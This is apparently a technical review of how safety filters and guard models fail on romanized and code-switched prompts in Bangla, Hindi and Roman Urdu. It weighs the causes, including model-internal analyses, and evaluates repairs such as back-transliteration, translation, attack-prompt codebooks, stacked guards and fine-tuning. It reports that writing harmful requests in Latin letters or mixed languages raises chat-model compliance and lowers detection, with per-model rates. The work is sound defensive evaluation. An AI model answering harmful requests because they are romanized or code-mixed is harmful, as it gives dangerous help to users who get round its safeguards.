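The overlap was typically below 0.3. Two sets of 100 units with an overlap of 0.3 have about 46 units in common. Romanized text shared almost no such units with English, so the models didn't simply treat it as English. In the smallest Llama model, the overlap for neurons rose in the middle layers but peaked at only about 0.3, which suggests that the difference isn't confined to the tokenizer. Larger models showed the same separation, although they understood romanized text better.

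These results may exaggerate the separation because Verma and colleagues chose units that distinguish languages, and script is an obvious clue to the language. Other units may represent the meaning that both versions share. In a further experiment, the models' output depended most on units that stayed the same when the surface of the text changed. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) also found that a simple change to a model's internal state could switch the script of its output without changing its meaning.

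A model can therefore represent meaning partly separately from script. A filter might base its decision on features of meaning shared across scripts, on features tied to one script, or on both. If all its safety examples were in standard script, either kind could have worked well during training, but only the shared kind would also work on romanized text. Neither study tested safety filters, so this explanation of the gap is plausible but not demonstrated.

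### Information lost in romanization

Some letters that are distinct in Bangla script are written the same way in Latin script. Short and long *i* both become "i", and several letters become "n". People commonly write both পড়া ("to read") and পরা ("to wear") as "pora". Context usually shows which word the writer meant, as in "boi pora" (reading a book) and "shari pora" (wearing a sari).

Jawad and colleagues argue that such losses account for most of the damage. Part of their evidence is that converting romanized text back to Bangla script by fixed rules didn't improve the results. But a good model can use context, which fixed rules can't. Their comparison of romanization systems also points to a different explanation. The table shows translation scores on another 100-point scale, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and words.

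| Model | Bangla script | Avro | ISO 15919 | ITRANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2 | 43.2 | 30.1 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0 | 23.0 | 16.9 | 14.8 |

Avro, as Jawad and colleagues apply it, resembles the way people type and merges many letters. ISO 15919 keeps more of them distinct by adding accents, and ITRANS does so with capitals and doubled letters. Yet GPT-4o mini and Mistral did far worse with these two systems than with Avro, and only Gemini did slightly better with ISO 15919. This suggests that lost information is not the main problem. A likely reason for the worse results is that few people write Bangla this way, so the models had little chance to learn it.

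In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained pairs of small text encoders from scratch, one in the original script and one in Latin letters, using the same documents and the same amount of computation for both. They then tested the encoders on five tasks, including recognizing topics, intentions and names. The Hindi encoders averaged 81.0 in Devanagari and 80.7 in plain Latin letters, and the Arabic encoders averaged 80.3 in Arabic script and 80.7 in Latin letters. Russian and Vietnamese also showed no notable loss, even though the conversion removed the marks that distinguish Vietnamese tones.

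The score for Chinese fell from 78.4 to 74.1, and the score for Japanese fell by about 3 points. The losses were greater in tasks that label individual words. When the encoders classified whole sentences, which is closer to what a filter does, romanization made little difference even in these two languages, presumably because the rest of the sentence resolved most ambiguities. However, Ebing and colleagues used programs that spell a word the same way every time, so their result doesn't show that an encoder could handle the many spellings in real Arabizi or Roman Urdu equally well.

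The Bangla test provides further evidence against lost information as the main cause. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all three written forms, and it missed no more than 1% of the unsafe prompts in any of them. Most of the safe prompts in that test were easy to recognize, so the task was easier than real filtering. Still, most of the unsafe romanized prompts must have contained enough information to be recognized as unsafe. Lost distinctions may matter more in very short messages, or when a prompt's meaning depends on one ambiguous word.

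### Broad pretraining and narrow safety training

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Jayakumar and colleagues note that these collections contain a lot of romanized text that nobody deliberately included. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. According to Kabir and colleagues, the training data for guard models often covers low-resource languages only through machine translation, which normally produces standard script. A model can therefore learn to understand Roman Urdu from web pages without learning to recognize a harmful request in it.

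This mismatch would explain why four of the chat models in the Bangla test complied with more harmful requests written in Latin letters, even though they still seemed to understand them. Command A+ and TigerLLM often seemed not to understand these requests, so their problem was probably in reading the text. More safety examples might do little for such models until they can read it.

A model can also understand a request without recognizing that it is harmful, or recognize the harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal differently internally, so a model might recognize harm and still answer. This doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-4.1 mini's results. With romanized Bangla, its miss rate as a classifier and its compliance rate as an assistant both rose by about 9 points, which suggests that it had trouble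 recognizing the harm.

The evidence for guard models is less direct. Narrow safety training could explain why romanization hurt IndicGuard, which is based on Gemma, far more than the general-purpose Gemma 4. But IndicGuard has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the Gemma 4 model in the test has 31 billion, so IndicGuard may handle romanized Bangla less well because it is smaller.

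A more specific hypothesis is that refusal depends on internal representations resembling those of harmful English requests. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average internal state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones:

*r* = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

They then calculate the dot product *h* · *r* to measure how far another prompt's internal state *h* points in that direction. If the hypothesis is right, romanized requests that the model understands but doesn't refuse should have low values, and artificially raising those values should make the model refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured this for prompts in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili, but it compared literal translations with culturally adapted prompts, not different written forms.

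The hypothesis fits the finding that filters did better on mixed prompts containing English than on full translations, but a simpler explanation is that the filters recognized the English words. Resemblance to English also doesn't easily explain why filters do better on Bangla written in its own script than in Latin letters, since the words are the same in both. The idea is still a hypothesis about chat models' refusals, and there is little direct evidence on whether it applies to filters.

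### What attribution scores show about mixed prompts

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) studied which words influence a chat model when it answers a harmful mixed-language prompt. They tested three models on prompts that mixed English with one of ten other languages. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the words. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

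| Model | Harmful replies, English prompts | Harmful replies, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 9% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 72% |

These are averages for the more general of two prompt sets. The rates also rose for German and Spanish, which normally use Latin letters, so romanization can't be the only cause. But the study includes no comparison with the same prompts written entirely in the other language, and the models may be less safe in that language even without mixing. Native speakers disagreed with GPT-4o on 17% of the Hindi replies and 20% of the Bengali replies they checked.

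To measure each word's influence, Banerjee and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral input, moves gradually to the real one and records how sensitive the output is to each part of the input along the way:

attribution of part *i* = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>) × average of ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> between *b* and *x*

Here *x* is the real input, *b* is the neutral one, *F* is the output being explained, and ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> is the change in *F* for a small change in part *i*. In one example, Mistral declined to answer a hostile question about immigrants in English but answered one in mixed Hindi and English. Three important words in the mixed question had much lower scores than their English counterparts:

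| Word in the mixed question | Score in English | Score in mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| nuksan ("damage") | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| immigrants | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| deface | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| sites | 0.51 | 0.52 |

"Immigrants" and "deface" stay in English in the mixed question, so an unfamiliar spelling can't explain why their scores fell. The comparison may not be exact, however, because the two questions may not have been translations of each other. The English score of 0.79 is listed for "waste" in the paper's text but for "deface" in its table.

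For the full set of prompts, Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words by influence and gave each an importance of one divided by its rank. A word that falls from first to fourth place loses 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while one that falls from tenth to fortieth loses 0.075. Hostile words tended to lose importance where replies became harmful, but scores changed little where replies stayed harmless. The paper presents these shifts mainly as word clouds, without their average size or a test of whether they could be due to chance.

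Even a well-measured shift wouldn't prove that the model overlooked those words. Suppose a filter raises an alarm only if it recognizes both "kill" and "neighbor", because "kill" alone might refer to weeds. Its output is *F* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is 1 if it recognizes "kill" and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the same for "neighbor". When it recognizes both, integrated gradients gives each word a score of 0.5. If it doesn't recognize "neighbor" because the word is in another language, *b* is 0 and both scores fall to 0, even though the filter still recognizes "kill".

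Comparing the scores is also a problem because they describe different replies. The English scores describe how words contributed to a refusal, and the mixed scores describe how they contributed to a harmful answer, so the two could differ regardless of why the model answered the mixed prompt. A stronger test would replace the internal representation of a word in the mixed prompt with the one from the English prompt and check whether the refusal returns.

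In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues translated only the most toxic words of an English question. This didn't reproduce the full effect of a mixed prompt, and they conclude that the surrounding context matters more than those words. However, they also asked for a mixed-language answer and didn't test the same request with an unchanged English question, so the effect of the answer's language is unclear.

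### How to tell the explanations apart

A tester can distinguish most of these explanations with requests that a filter catches in standard script but misses in another form:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More pieces | Compare equally common spellings that split into different numbers of tokens | The filter misses the spellings with more tokens more often |
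| Different internal position | Replace the internal representation of the missed version with that of the standard-script version | The filter now catches the request |
| Lost information | Give the missed version to bilingual readers and other models | They can't tell what it asks for either |
| Poor understanding | Ask the filter's underlying model to translate the missed version | The translation is wrong, although bilingual readers understand the request |
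| Narrow safety training | Ask for the same translation | The translation is right, although the filter missed the request |

More than one cause can apply. Narrow safety training, for example, may explain why a different internal position matters. The translation test needs the model from before its safety training, because guard models often can only assign labels. That earlier model may translate a request correctly only because someone asked it to, so a correct translation shows that it can understand the text, but not that the filter uses this ability.

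The evidence favors unfamiliarity with romanized text over token count or lost information as the explanation for the effect of romanization. Some models, such as Command A+, seem to have trouble understanding romanized Bangla. Others understand it but recognize or refuse harmful requests less reliably, as would be expected if their safety training was narrow. It isn't clear which problem affects the guard models more, because nobody appears to have run the translation test on them.

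For code-switching, the best-supported explanation is that filters are weaker in the other language than in English. This would explain why mixed prompts score below English ones but above full translations, and why adding foreign words to Bangla-script prompts has a small effect. It doesn't explain the results for suicidal messages in mixed Roman Urdu. The attribution study suggests that mixing can change how a model uses even familiar English words, but it can't show whether that change causes the failure.

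## Repairs that leave the classifier unchanged: conversion, translation and extra checks

If a filter misses romanized requests because it was trained on little romanized text, a team can convert the requests into a form the filter handles better. This needs no access to the filter's internals, which helps when the filter comes from another company. Other repairs add a second check before or after the model answers. All these repairs add time, and several introduce errors.

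### Converting romanized text back to its standard script

In back-transliteration, a detector decides whether a message is romanized and in which language, and a converter then rewrites it in that language's standard script for the filter to read. In a mixed message, the converter should change only the romanized words, so "kal morning mein meri ek meeting hai" becomes "कल morning में मेरी एक meeting है". The English words left in Latin letters should cause few extra misses, since mixing scripts raised the general models' average miss rate by only about 2 points in the Bangla test.

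A converter that follows fixed rules needs the least computing and adds almost no delay. Jawad and colleagues tried one on romanized Bangla and found a character error rate of 0.14 to 0.21. This rate is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. If errors struck characters independently, only 31% to 47% of five-character words would be correct. Real errors cluster in certain letters, so the share is probably higher, but many words would still be wrong.

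The converted text didn't help the models translate. The scores below measure overlap with a human translation in characters and words, out of 100.

| Model | Bangla script | Romanized | Converted back by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |

Both models did slightly worse on the converted text than on the romanized text, probably because the rules commit to one reading of each word. A model can use context to interpret an ambiguous spelling such as "pora", but once the converter has written the wrong Bangla word, the model has to detect the error. The rules would probably make even more mistakes on everyday spelling, which varies, whereas the test text followed a single romanization convention.

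A learned converter can use context. Nobody appears to have tested one in front of a safety filter, but another of Jawad and colleagues' tasks gives some idea of how well one might work. They gave models dialect sentences, written in either Bangla script or romanized text, and had them produce standard Bangla in Bangla script. Each prompt included 36 worked examples.

| Model | Score from Bangla script | Score from romanized text |
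|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 56.7 | 48.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7 | 28.7 |

Copying the dialect sentence unchanged in Bangla script would score 39.7. Gemini scored far higher from romanized text, so it must have recovered most of the words. Mistral did worse. These scores don't measure conversion alone, because the task also involves replacing dialect words. But they suggest a strong model could convert romanized Bangla well and a weak one could not.

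A learned converter writes its output piece by piece, so longer messages take longer to convert. The delay affects only people who write in romanized text. Smaller, specialized converters should be faster. *Indi-RomCoM* used one, Aksharantar, which covers 21 Indian languages, but used it in the opposite direction, to romanize text.

### How accurate a conversion needs to be

Suppose a filter catches 70% of harmful romanized requests and 85% of the same requests in standard script. A converter preserves the harmful meaning in 90% of cases. If the filter catches 85% of those and none of the others, it catches

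0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%

of the requests, an improvement of 6.5 points. The converter has to preserve the meaning in at least 70/85, or 82%, of cases to do any good. Below that, the filter would do better with the original text.

The real guard models can tolerate more conversion errors. In the Bangla test, PolyGuard flagged 39.6% of the unsafe prompts in romanized form and 67.3% in Bangla script, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 59%. For IndicGuard the minimum is 53%. Llama Guard 3 flagged more unsafe prompts in romanized form than in Bangla script, so even a perfect converter would lower its catch rate, though it would also reduce the share of safe prompts flagged from 19.8% to 1.0%.

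A team can also run the filter on both the original and converted versions of a message and block it if either version is flagged. In the invented example, this catches at least 76.5% of the harmful requests, because the filter catches that many on the converted version alone. If misses on the two versions were independent, the filter would miss 0.30 × 0.235, or about 7%, of the harmful requests and catch about 93%. The true catch rate is probably lower, because some requests are hard to recognize in any form.

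False alarms increase too. If the filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages in romanized form and 2% after conversion, the combined rate is at least 3% and at most the sum, 5%. The team therefore has to compare this arrangement with lowering the threshold for romanized text, which also catches more harmful messages while raising more false alarms, but needs no converter.

Most users still have to wait for the conversion when the filter checks both the original message and the converted version. The filter can check the original while the converter runs and block the message immediately if it finds harm. But a message that passes this check must wait for the second one, and nearly all harmless messages pass.

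### Translating the message into English

Many filters work best in English, so a team might translate every message before filtering it. This handles romanization and mixing in one step and lets one English filter serve all languages. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, cite earlier research in which translating a text and then classifying it detected toxicity better than multilingual classifiers did, especially in low-resource languages. They also warn that the meaning of a jailbreak prompt can drift in translation.

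Like the filter, the translator may handle romanized text poorly. In Jawad and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5's BLEU score for translating into English fell from 38.0 with Bangla script to 24.6 with romanized text, and Gemini's fell from 46.4 to 40.1. Translation is therefore a less reliable repair for romanized prompts, particularly for a team that wants a small, fast translator.

A team can train the translator and leave the filter unchanged. Mistral 7B's BLEU score on romanized text rose from 7.8 to 61.6 after training on about 1,000 sentences. But the size of the improvement is unclear, because the model scored only 36.9 on a second metric, which counts characters and words. The two scores are hard to reconcile, since with Bangla script the second score was higher than BLEU (80.4 against 73.6).

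Dialect and slang are particularly hard to translate. Before extra training, the models completely mistranslated 27.4% of the sentences whose vocabulary differed most from standard Bangla, compared with 13.4% of those that differed least. A filter that depends on translation may therefore miss more of the requests that contain local slang.

Some translation errors also produce normal-looking text. When Jawad and colleagues added example translations to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B replaced 5.9% of its previously correct translations with fluent English sentences unrelated to the original, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% for the other models. If the original was a harmful request, the filter would receive a harmless sentence and pass it with high confidence, so a rule that holds back uncertain cases wouldn't help. A language model used as a translator might also soften a harmful request, refuse to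 translate it, or answer it instead of translating it.

The filter should therefore check the original as well as the translation. Bilingual readers should also review a sample of the translated messages that passed the filter, because the English text alone doesn't show what the translation left out.

### Comparing messages with known English attacks

Alanova and colleagues tested a method that needs neither translation nor training. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A multilingual embedding model is supposed to give similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so the embedding of an Arabic message should be close to that of its English equivalent.

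They assembled a codebook of 13,811 English attack prompts and turned each into a list of 1,024 numbers. The system does the same with every incoming message, *x*, and compares it with each codebook entry, *c*:

*s*(*x*) = the largest value of *f*(*x*) · *c* over all entries *c*

Here *f*(*x*) is the message's embedding, and the dot product measures similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If a message has similarities of 0.41, 0.58 and 0.71 with three entries, its score is 0.71. The system would block it at a threshold of 0.66, which Alanova and colleagues used for all languages in one configuration. The comparisons take about 14 million multiplications, which a computer can do in milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from computing the message's embedding.

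They translated English test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation programs. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts the system caught with their main embedding model when allowed to flag at most 1% of the safe ones. Prompt injections are texts that try to override a system's instructions.

| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the same dataset as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
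| Prompt injections from another dataset | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, a set of varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad safety dataset | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The method transferred well to other languages on the second dataset, which mostly contains standard attack wordings, but it failed in every language on Aegis. It caught fewer unsafe Aegis prompts in English than in translation, so language can't be the main reason. The codebook finds messages that resemble its entries, and a harmful request in someone's own words may resemble none of them. This seriously limits the method for ordinary users' requests in Roman Urdu, which are unlikely to follow the wording of well-known English attacks.

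The method looks better in another of the study's experiments, where it reduced successful attacks across three chat models by 96.2% on average for the first dataset and by 18.6% for Aegis. This experiment presumably used a lower threshold with more false alarms, because a filter that catches only a fifth to a quarter of unsafe prompts could hardly prevent 96% of successful attacks. In a separate test on the same dataset, the full codebook caught 98% of the unsafe English prompts but also flagged 80% of the safe ones.

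Enlarging the codebook doesn't solve the problem by itself. With only a quarter of the entries, the system caught 95% of the unsafe English prompts and flagged 63% of the safe ones. A message's score is its largest similarity to any entry, so adding an entry can raise the score but never lower it. Unless the team also raises the threshold, a larger codebook catches more unsafe prompts but also flags more safe ones.

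Alanova and colleagues did not test romanized or mixed-language text. A team can check whether the method might work on such text by comparing the embeddings of each request in standard script and in romanized form. If the embeddings are similar, the codebook may at least catch repeated attacks, and the team can add romanized prompts that its filter has missed. If they are far apart, the English entries will be of little use.

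### Asking the model itself, or adding a guard

A team without a suitable filter might ask the chat model to classify each message before answering it. Kabir and colleagues estimated the effect of this check from the labels and replies they had already collected. They counted a prompt as refused if the model had labeled it Harmful or Severe, and otherwise used its original reply.

The check reduced the six models' average compliance with Harmful and Severe prompts from 35.8% to 30.2% in Bangla script, from 36.6% to 30.5% in the code-switched version and from 34.0% to 29.1% in romanized text. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1 mini on romanized prompts, from 53.0% to 43.1%. Depending on the model and written form, the check also blocked 5% to 29% of Offensive prompts, which usually deserve an answer.

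The benefit is small partly because a model that fails to recognize a harmful request when answering it often also fails when classifying it, so the check tends to catch requests the model would have refused anyway. In Bangla script, the models labeled about 60% of the Severe prompts Harmful or Severe. Those prompts alone make up 29% of all Harmful and Severe prompts, but the check removed only 16% of the harmful compliance.

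Choosing a better model can make more difference than adding a check. In Bangla script, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 24.3% of the requests without a check, while the other five models complied with 27.4% to 36.7% with one. The check also adds a second call to a large model. A team can run it while the model drafts its reply, which saves time but wastes the draft whenever the check blocks the message.

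A separate guard model is useful because it may make different mistakes from the chat model. Kabir and colleagues simulated adding a guard, using the three from their classification test. They didn't test X-Guard (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025), which they describe as covering low-resource and code-switched input. In the table, "expected compliance" is the compliance rate without a guard multiplied by the share of requests that the guard doesn't flag. This is what the average would be if the guard were equally likely to flag requests that the models refused and requests that they complied with.

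| Guard and written form | Harmful and Severe prompts flagged | Expected compliance | Actual compliance | Offensive prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Bangla script | 47.5% | 18.8% | 27.5% | 26.8% |
| PolyGuard, Bangla script | 68.9% | 11.1% | 19.6% | 62.1% |
| IndicGuard, Bangla script | 71.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, romanized | 53.6% | 15.8% | 19.3% | 30.3% |
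| PolyGuard, romanized | 42.9% | 19.4% | 22.5% | 28.7% |
| IndicGuard, romanized | 39.4% | 20.6% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

All three guards reduced compliance more than the models' own verdicts did. But actual compliance was higher than expected in every row, so the guards tend to miss the same prompts as the models. Multiplying two safeguards' miss rates will therefore underestimate their combined miss rate.

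PolyGuard and IndicGuard brought average compliance down to between 16.5% and 22.6% across the three written forms, but they also blocked more than 60% of the Offensive prompts in Bangla script. They blocked less than a third of these prompts in romanized form, but they also missed many more dangerous requests. Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance the most on romanized text, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts. All three need further work before they would be an attractive repair for romanized Bangla.

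### Checking the reply

An output filter doesn't have to interpret the user's message. If a model answers a question in romanized Hindi with harmful instructions in plain English, an ordinary English filter has a good chance of catching them.

*Indi-RomCoM* measured how often this happens. It gave models romanized prompts that mixed an Indian language with English, instructed them to answer in the same language and script, and counted the replies that were mainly in English.

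| Model | Replies counted as English |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9% |
| Sarvam 30B, trained for Indian languages | 26.1% |
| Airavata 7B, trained for Hindi | 16.5% |

Four small open models exceeded 98%, and an output filter could help most with models like these. Stronger models and those trained for Indian languages followed the instruction more often. An English output filter will therefore lose some of its advantage as models get better at answering people in their own way of writing.

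Suppose an output filter catches 90% of harmful replies in English and 50% of those in romanized or mixed text. If 99% of the harmful replies are in English, it catches 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 of them, or just under 90%. If 36% are in English, it catches 64%.

The figures from *Indi-RomCoM* need some caution. Two of its own models, trained to answer in romanized, mixed text, still got a rate of 99.9%. *Indi-RomCoM* attributes this to the Latin letters in the replies, so the measure may count some romanized replies as English. Three other models, from two families, have identical results throughout, which may be a copying error. The benchmark also covers mathematics, sentiment and other mostly harmless tasks, so harmful requests may lead to a different mix of reply languages. An operator should have bilingual readers label the language of a sample of its own model's replies.

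The prompt can change the language of the reply too. When the benchmark's prompts included three mixed-language examples, models answered in English much less often on classification tasks. A user can also ask for an answer in Roman Urdu. An operator could make its model always answer in English, but that would make the service worse for people who write in romanized text because they are more comfortable in a language other than English.

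Even an English reply may contain nothing for the filter to detect. "Yes, that should be enough" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so the output filter should also receive the user's message, which means it still has to process romanized text. An output filter is also little help when a model fails to detect a hint of suicidal thinking. The model might respond with cheerful advice about sleep, which looks fine by itself although the person needed something else.

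Checking replies can add the most noticeable delay, because the filter has to wait for the model to write something. A service that normally displays words as the model produces them must either hold back the whole reply until it has been checked or check it in sections. Checking in sections lets the user see text sooner, but they may have read part of a harmful answer by the time the filter recognizes it.

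### Learning when to trust each signal

A team that already runs several filters has to decide what to do when they disagree. Blocking a message whenever any of them flags it produces many false alarms, and averaging their scores includes scores from filters that can't process the text. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, propose ToxGate, a system that learns how much weight to give each signal in each case.

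ToxGate combines a text encoder with three existing signals: Detoxify, an English toxicity model; a model trained to detect abuse in Indian languages; and a set of rules that looks for threats, sexual violence, targeted abuse and extreme slurs. For each signal, it calculates a gate between 0 and 1 from the text and the signal itself:

*h*<sub>combined</sub> = *h*<sub>text</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub>*u*<sub>3</sub>

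Here *h*<sub>text</sub> is the encoder's representation of the message, each *u* is a signal in a form that can be added to it, and each *g* is a gate. In a simplified case with single numbers, a Detoxify signal of 0.8 would contribute 0.72 with a gate of 0.9 and 0.16 with a gate of 0.2. A final classifier then uses the combined representation. The existing tools stay unchanged, but the team has to train ToxGate's new part on labeled messages. It also has to compute every signal, although it can do so in parallel.

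Chebolu and colleagues measured how well each signal worked on different kinds of posts in two datasets of mixed Hindi and English:

| Signal | English profanity found | Romanized slurs found | Harmless slang or quoted abuse flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 62.8% |
| Indian-language abuse model | 48.8% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| Rules | 5.6% | 54.4% | 5.5% |

Detoxify found almost all the English profanity but hardly any of the romanized slurs. The much simpler rules found eight times as many of those slurs and seldom flagged harmless slang. A list of explicit slurs in their common romanized spellings may therefore be one of the easiest useful additions to a filter, though it would not help with requests that contain none of those words.

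ToxGate outperformed the same encoder without extra signals in 10 of 12 tests on the kind of data it had trained on. The average gain was tiny, from 0.909 to 0.913 in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over abusive and harmless posts. When Chebolu and colleagues trained on one of the Hindi-English datasets and tested on the other, ToxGate averaged 0.632, compared with 0.565 for the encoder alone. One encoder in one direction accounts for more than half of that gain, and without it the average improvement is about 0.035. The gates also stayed mostly near the middle of their range, so there is only weak evidence that ToxGate learned to switch off unreliable signals.

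For romanized Hindi, it scored 0.768, slightly below the 0.770 of the encoder alone. This isn't surprising, because a gate can ignore a poor signal but can't make it recognize more words. Even if no two signals found the same romanized slur, the three together would find at most 74% of them, and the encoder would have to find the rest. All of these tests used social media posts, where abuse is often an insult or a threat. A request for dangerous help may be polite, and toxicity signals would then add little in any script.

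## Training on mixed-language and romanized data

Training the filter itself on romanized and code-switched text can teach it words that none of the existing tools recognize. This requires access to the filter's parameters and labeled examples, but it adds no delay once the filter is in use.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts with labels, from several sources.
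2. Write each prompt in every form that the filter has to handle.
3. Check that every form has enough harmless examples, including some on sensitive subjects.
4. Fine-tune the filter, which means continuing the training of an existing model on these examples.
5. Test it on requests, sources and writers that contributed nothing to the training.

The third step is easy to neglect when the aim is to catch more harmful prompts. If a team adds 2,000 harmful prompts in romanized Bangla and no harmless ones, all the romanized Bangla in the training data is labeled harmful, and the simplest rule that fits those examples is to block all romanized Bangla.

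### The BanglaShield experiment

Kabir and colleagues trained a filter called BanglaShield on prompts from the same collection as their test set. They started from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter text encoder for Indian languages that is less than a hundredth the size of Gemma 4 31B. They added a small layer that turns the encoder's representation of a prompt into a probability for each of four levels, from Safe to Severe. The training set had 7,172 prompts in three forms each, or 21,516 texts.

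Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which for one prompt is:

loss = −*w* × ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the filter assigns to the correct level, and *w* is that level's weight, usually larger for rarer levels. Before weighting, the loss for a prompt is 0.22 if *p* is 0.8 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. Kabir and colleagues trained the filter for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the highest macro-F1 on a separate development set.

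They also trained three versions, each on a single written form. The table shows macro-F1 on the test set, where randomly guessing each class as often as it occurs would score about 25.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-switched | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-switched only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
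| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script helped a lot with code-switched prompts, and training on code-switched prompts helped a lot with Bangla script, probably because about 60% of the words in a code-switched prompt are in Bangla script. Neither kind of training helped much with romanized text. The version trained on romanized text, in turn, gave the correct level to only 35.3% of the code-switched prompts, barely more than the 34.1% it would have got right by labelling every prompt safe.

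MuRIL's original training included pairs of the same text in Indian scripts and in Latin letters, so the encoder could already have learned that the two forms correspond. Yet safety training in one form carried over poorly to the other. This fits the idea that safety training can fail to carry over to romanized text even when a model has learned to process some of it, although MuRIL may also have learned romanized Bangla poorly.

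The version trained on all three forms had three times as many training texts as the others, so some of its advantage might come from the extra training. That can't explain the main result, because the single-form versions had equally many examples of the same requests and still scored 39.4, 42.9 and 80.2 on romanized prompts. Only the cause of the further rise from 80.2 to 84.4 is in doubt. A version trained on a third of the requests in each form, again 7,172 texts in all, would show how much of that rise comes from variety. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference as small as 87.2 versus 87.8 may be chance.

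Kabir and colleagues conclude that a stable filter needs romanized training data together with at least one of the other two forms. That is plausible, but they report no filter trained on exactly two forms. They also didn't vary the number of romanized examples, so a team with little money can't tell from their results whether it needs 7,000 of them or only a few hundred.

The full version had a miss rate of 0.7% in Bangla script, 1.0% on code-switched prompts and 0.4% on romanized ones, so by this measure the gap had closed. A smaller gap remained in judging how serious a prompt was. BanglaShield gave too low a level to 8.9% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 12.1% of the romanized ones. Of all 2,049 prompts, about 127 went from the correct level to a wrong one when romanized, and about 66 went the other way. McNemar's statistic for this difference is about 19, so chance is a very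 unlikely explanation. The difference matters to an operator that blocks Severe prompts but lets the model answer Offensive ones.

### Harmlessness or product complaints?

These miss rates are less impressive than they look, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product complaints made with the same templates as complaints in the training data. Kabir and colleagues made these test prompts from negative shop reviews. A program sorted each review by keyword into one of ten categories, such as packaging or size, and inserted it into that category's template to turn it into a customer support request.

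A filter could do well on this test without assessing harm, by recognizing the templates and flagging everything else. It would catch all 1,351 unsafe prompts and wrongly flag only the 122 safe prompts that don't follow a template, so 94% of its verdicts would be right.

BanglaShield did better than this. The paper doesn't give its false-positive rate, but the rate can be estimated from the F1 score for the Safe level. If *x* is the number of safe prompts flagged and *m* the number of unsafe prompts missed, then:

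F1 for Safe = 2(698 − *x*) / (2(698 − *x*) + *x* + *m*)

In Bangla script, this F1 is 0.981 and *m* is about 9, so the number of false alarms, *x*, is about 17. BanglaShield classified every complaint correctly, so all the false alarms must come from the 122 other safe prompts.

| | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts missed, of 1,351 | about 9 | about 14 | about 6 |
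| Safe prompts flagged, of 698 | about 17 | about 17 | about 23 |
| False-positive rate, all safe prompts | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| False-positive rate without the complaints | 14% | 14% | 19% |

The filter let through most of the 122 prompts, which shows that it had learned more than the templates. But it wrongly flagged about one in seven in Bangla script and almost one in five in romanized form. These rates are rough because there were so few prompts, and everyday messages might cause fewer false alarms because some of the prompts are deliberately ambiguous. Still, an operator whose users rarely complain about parcels should expect a false-alarm rate well above 2% or 3%.

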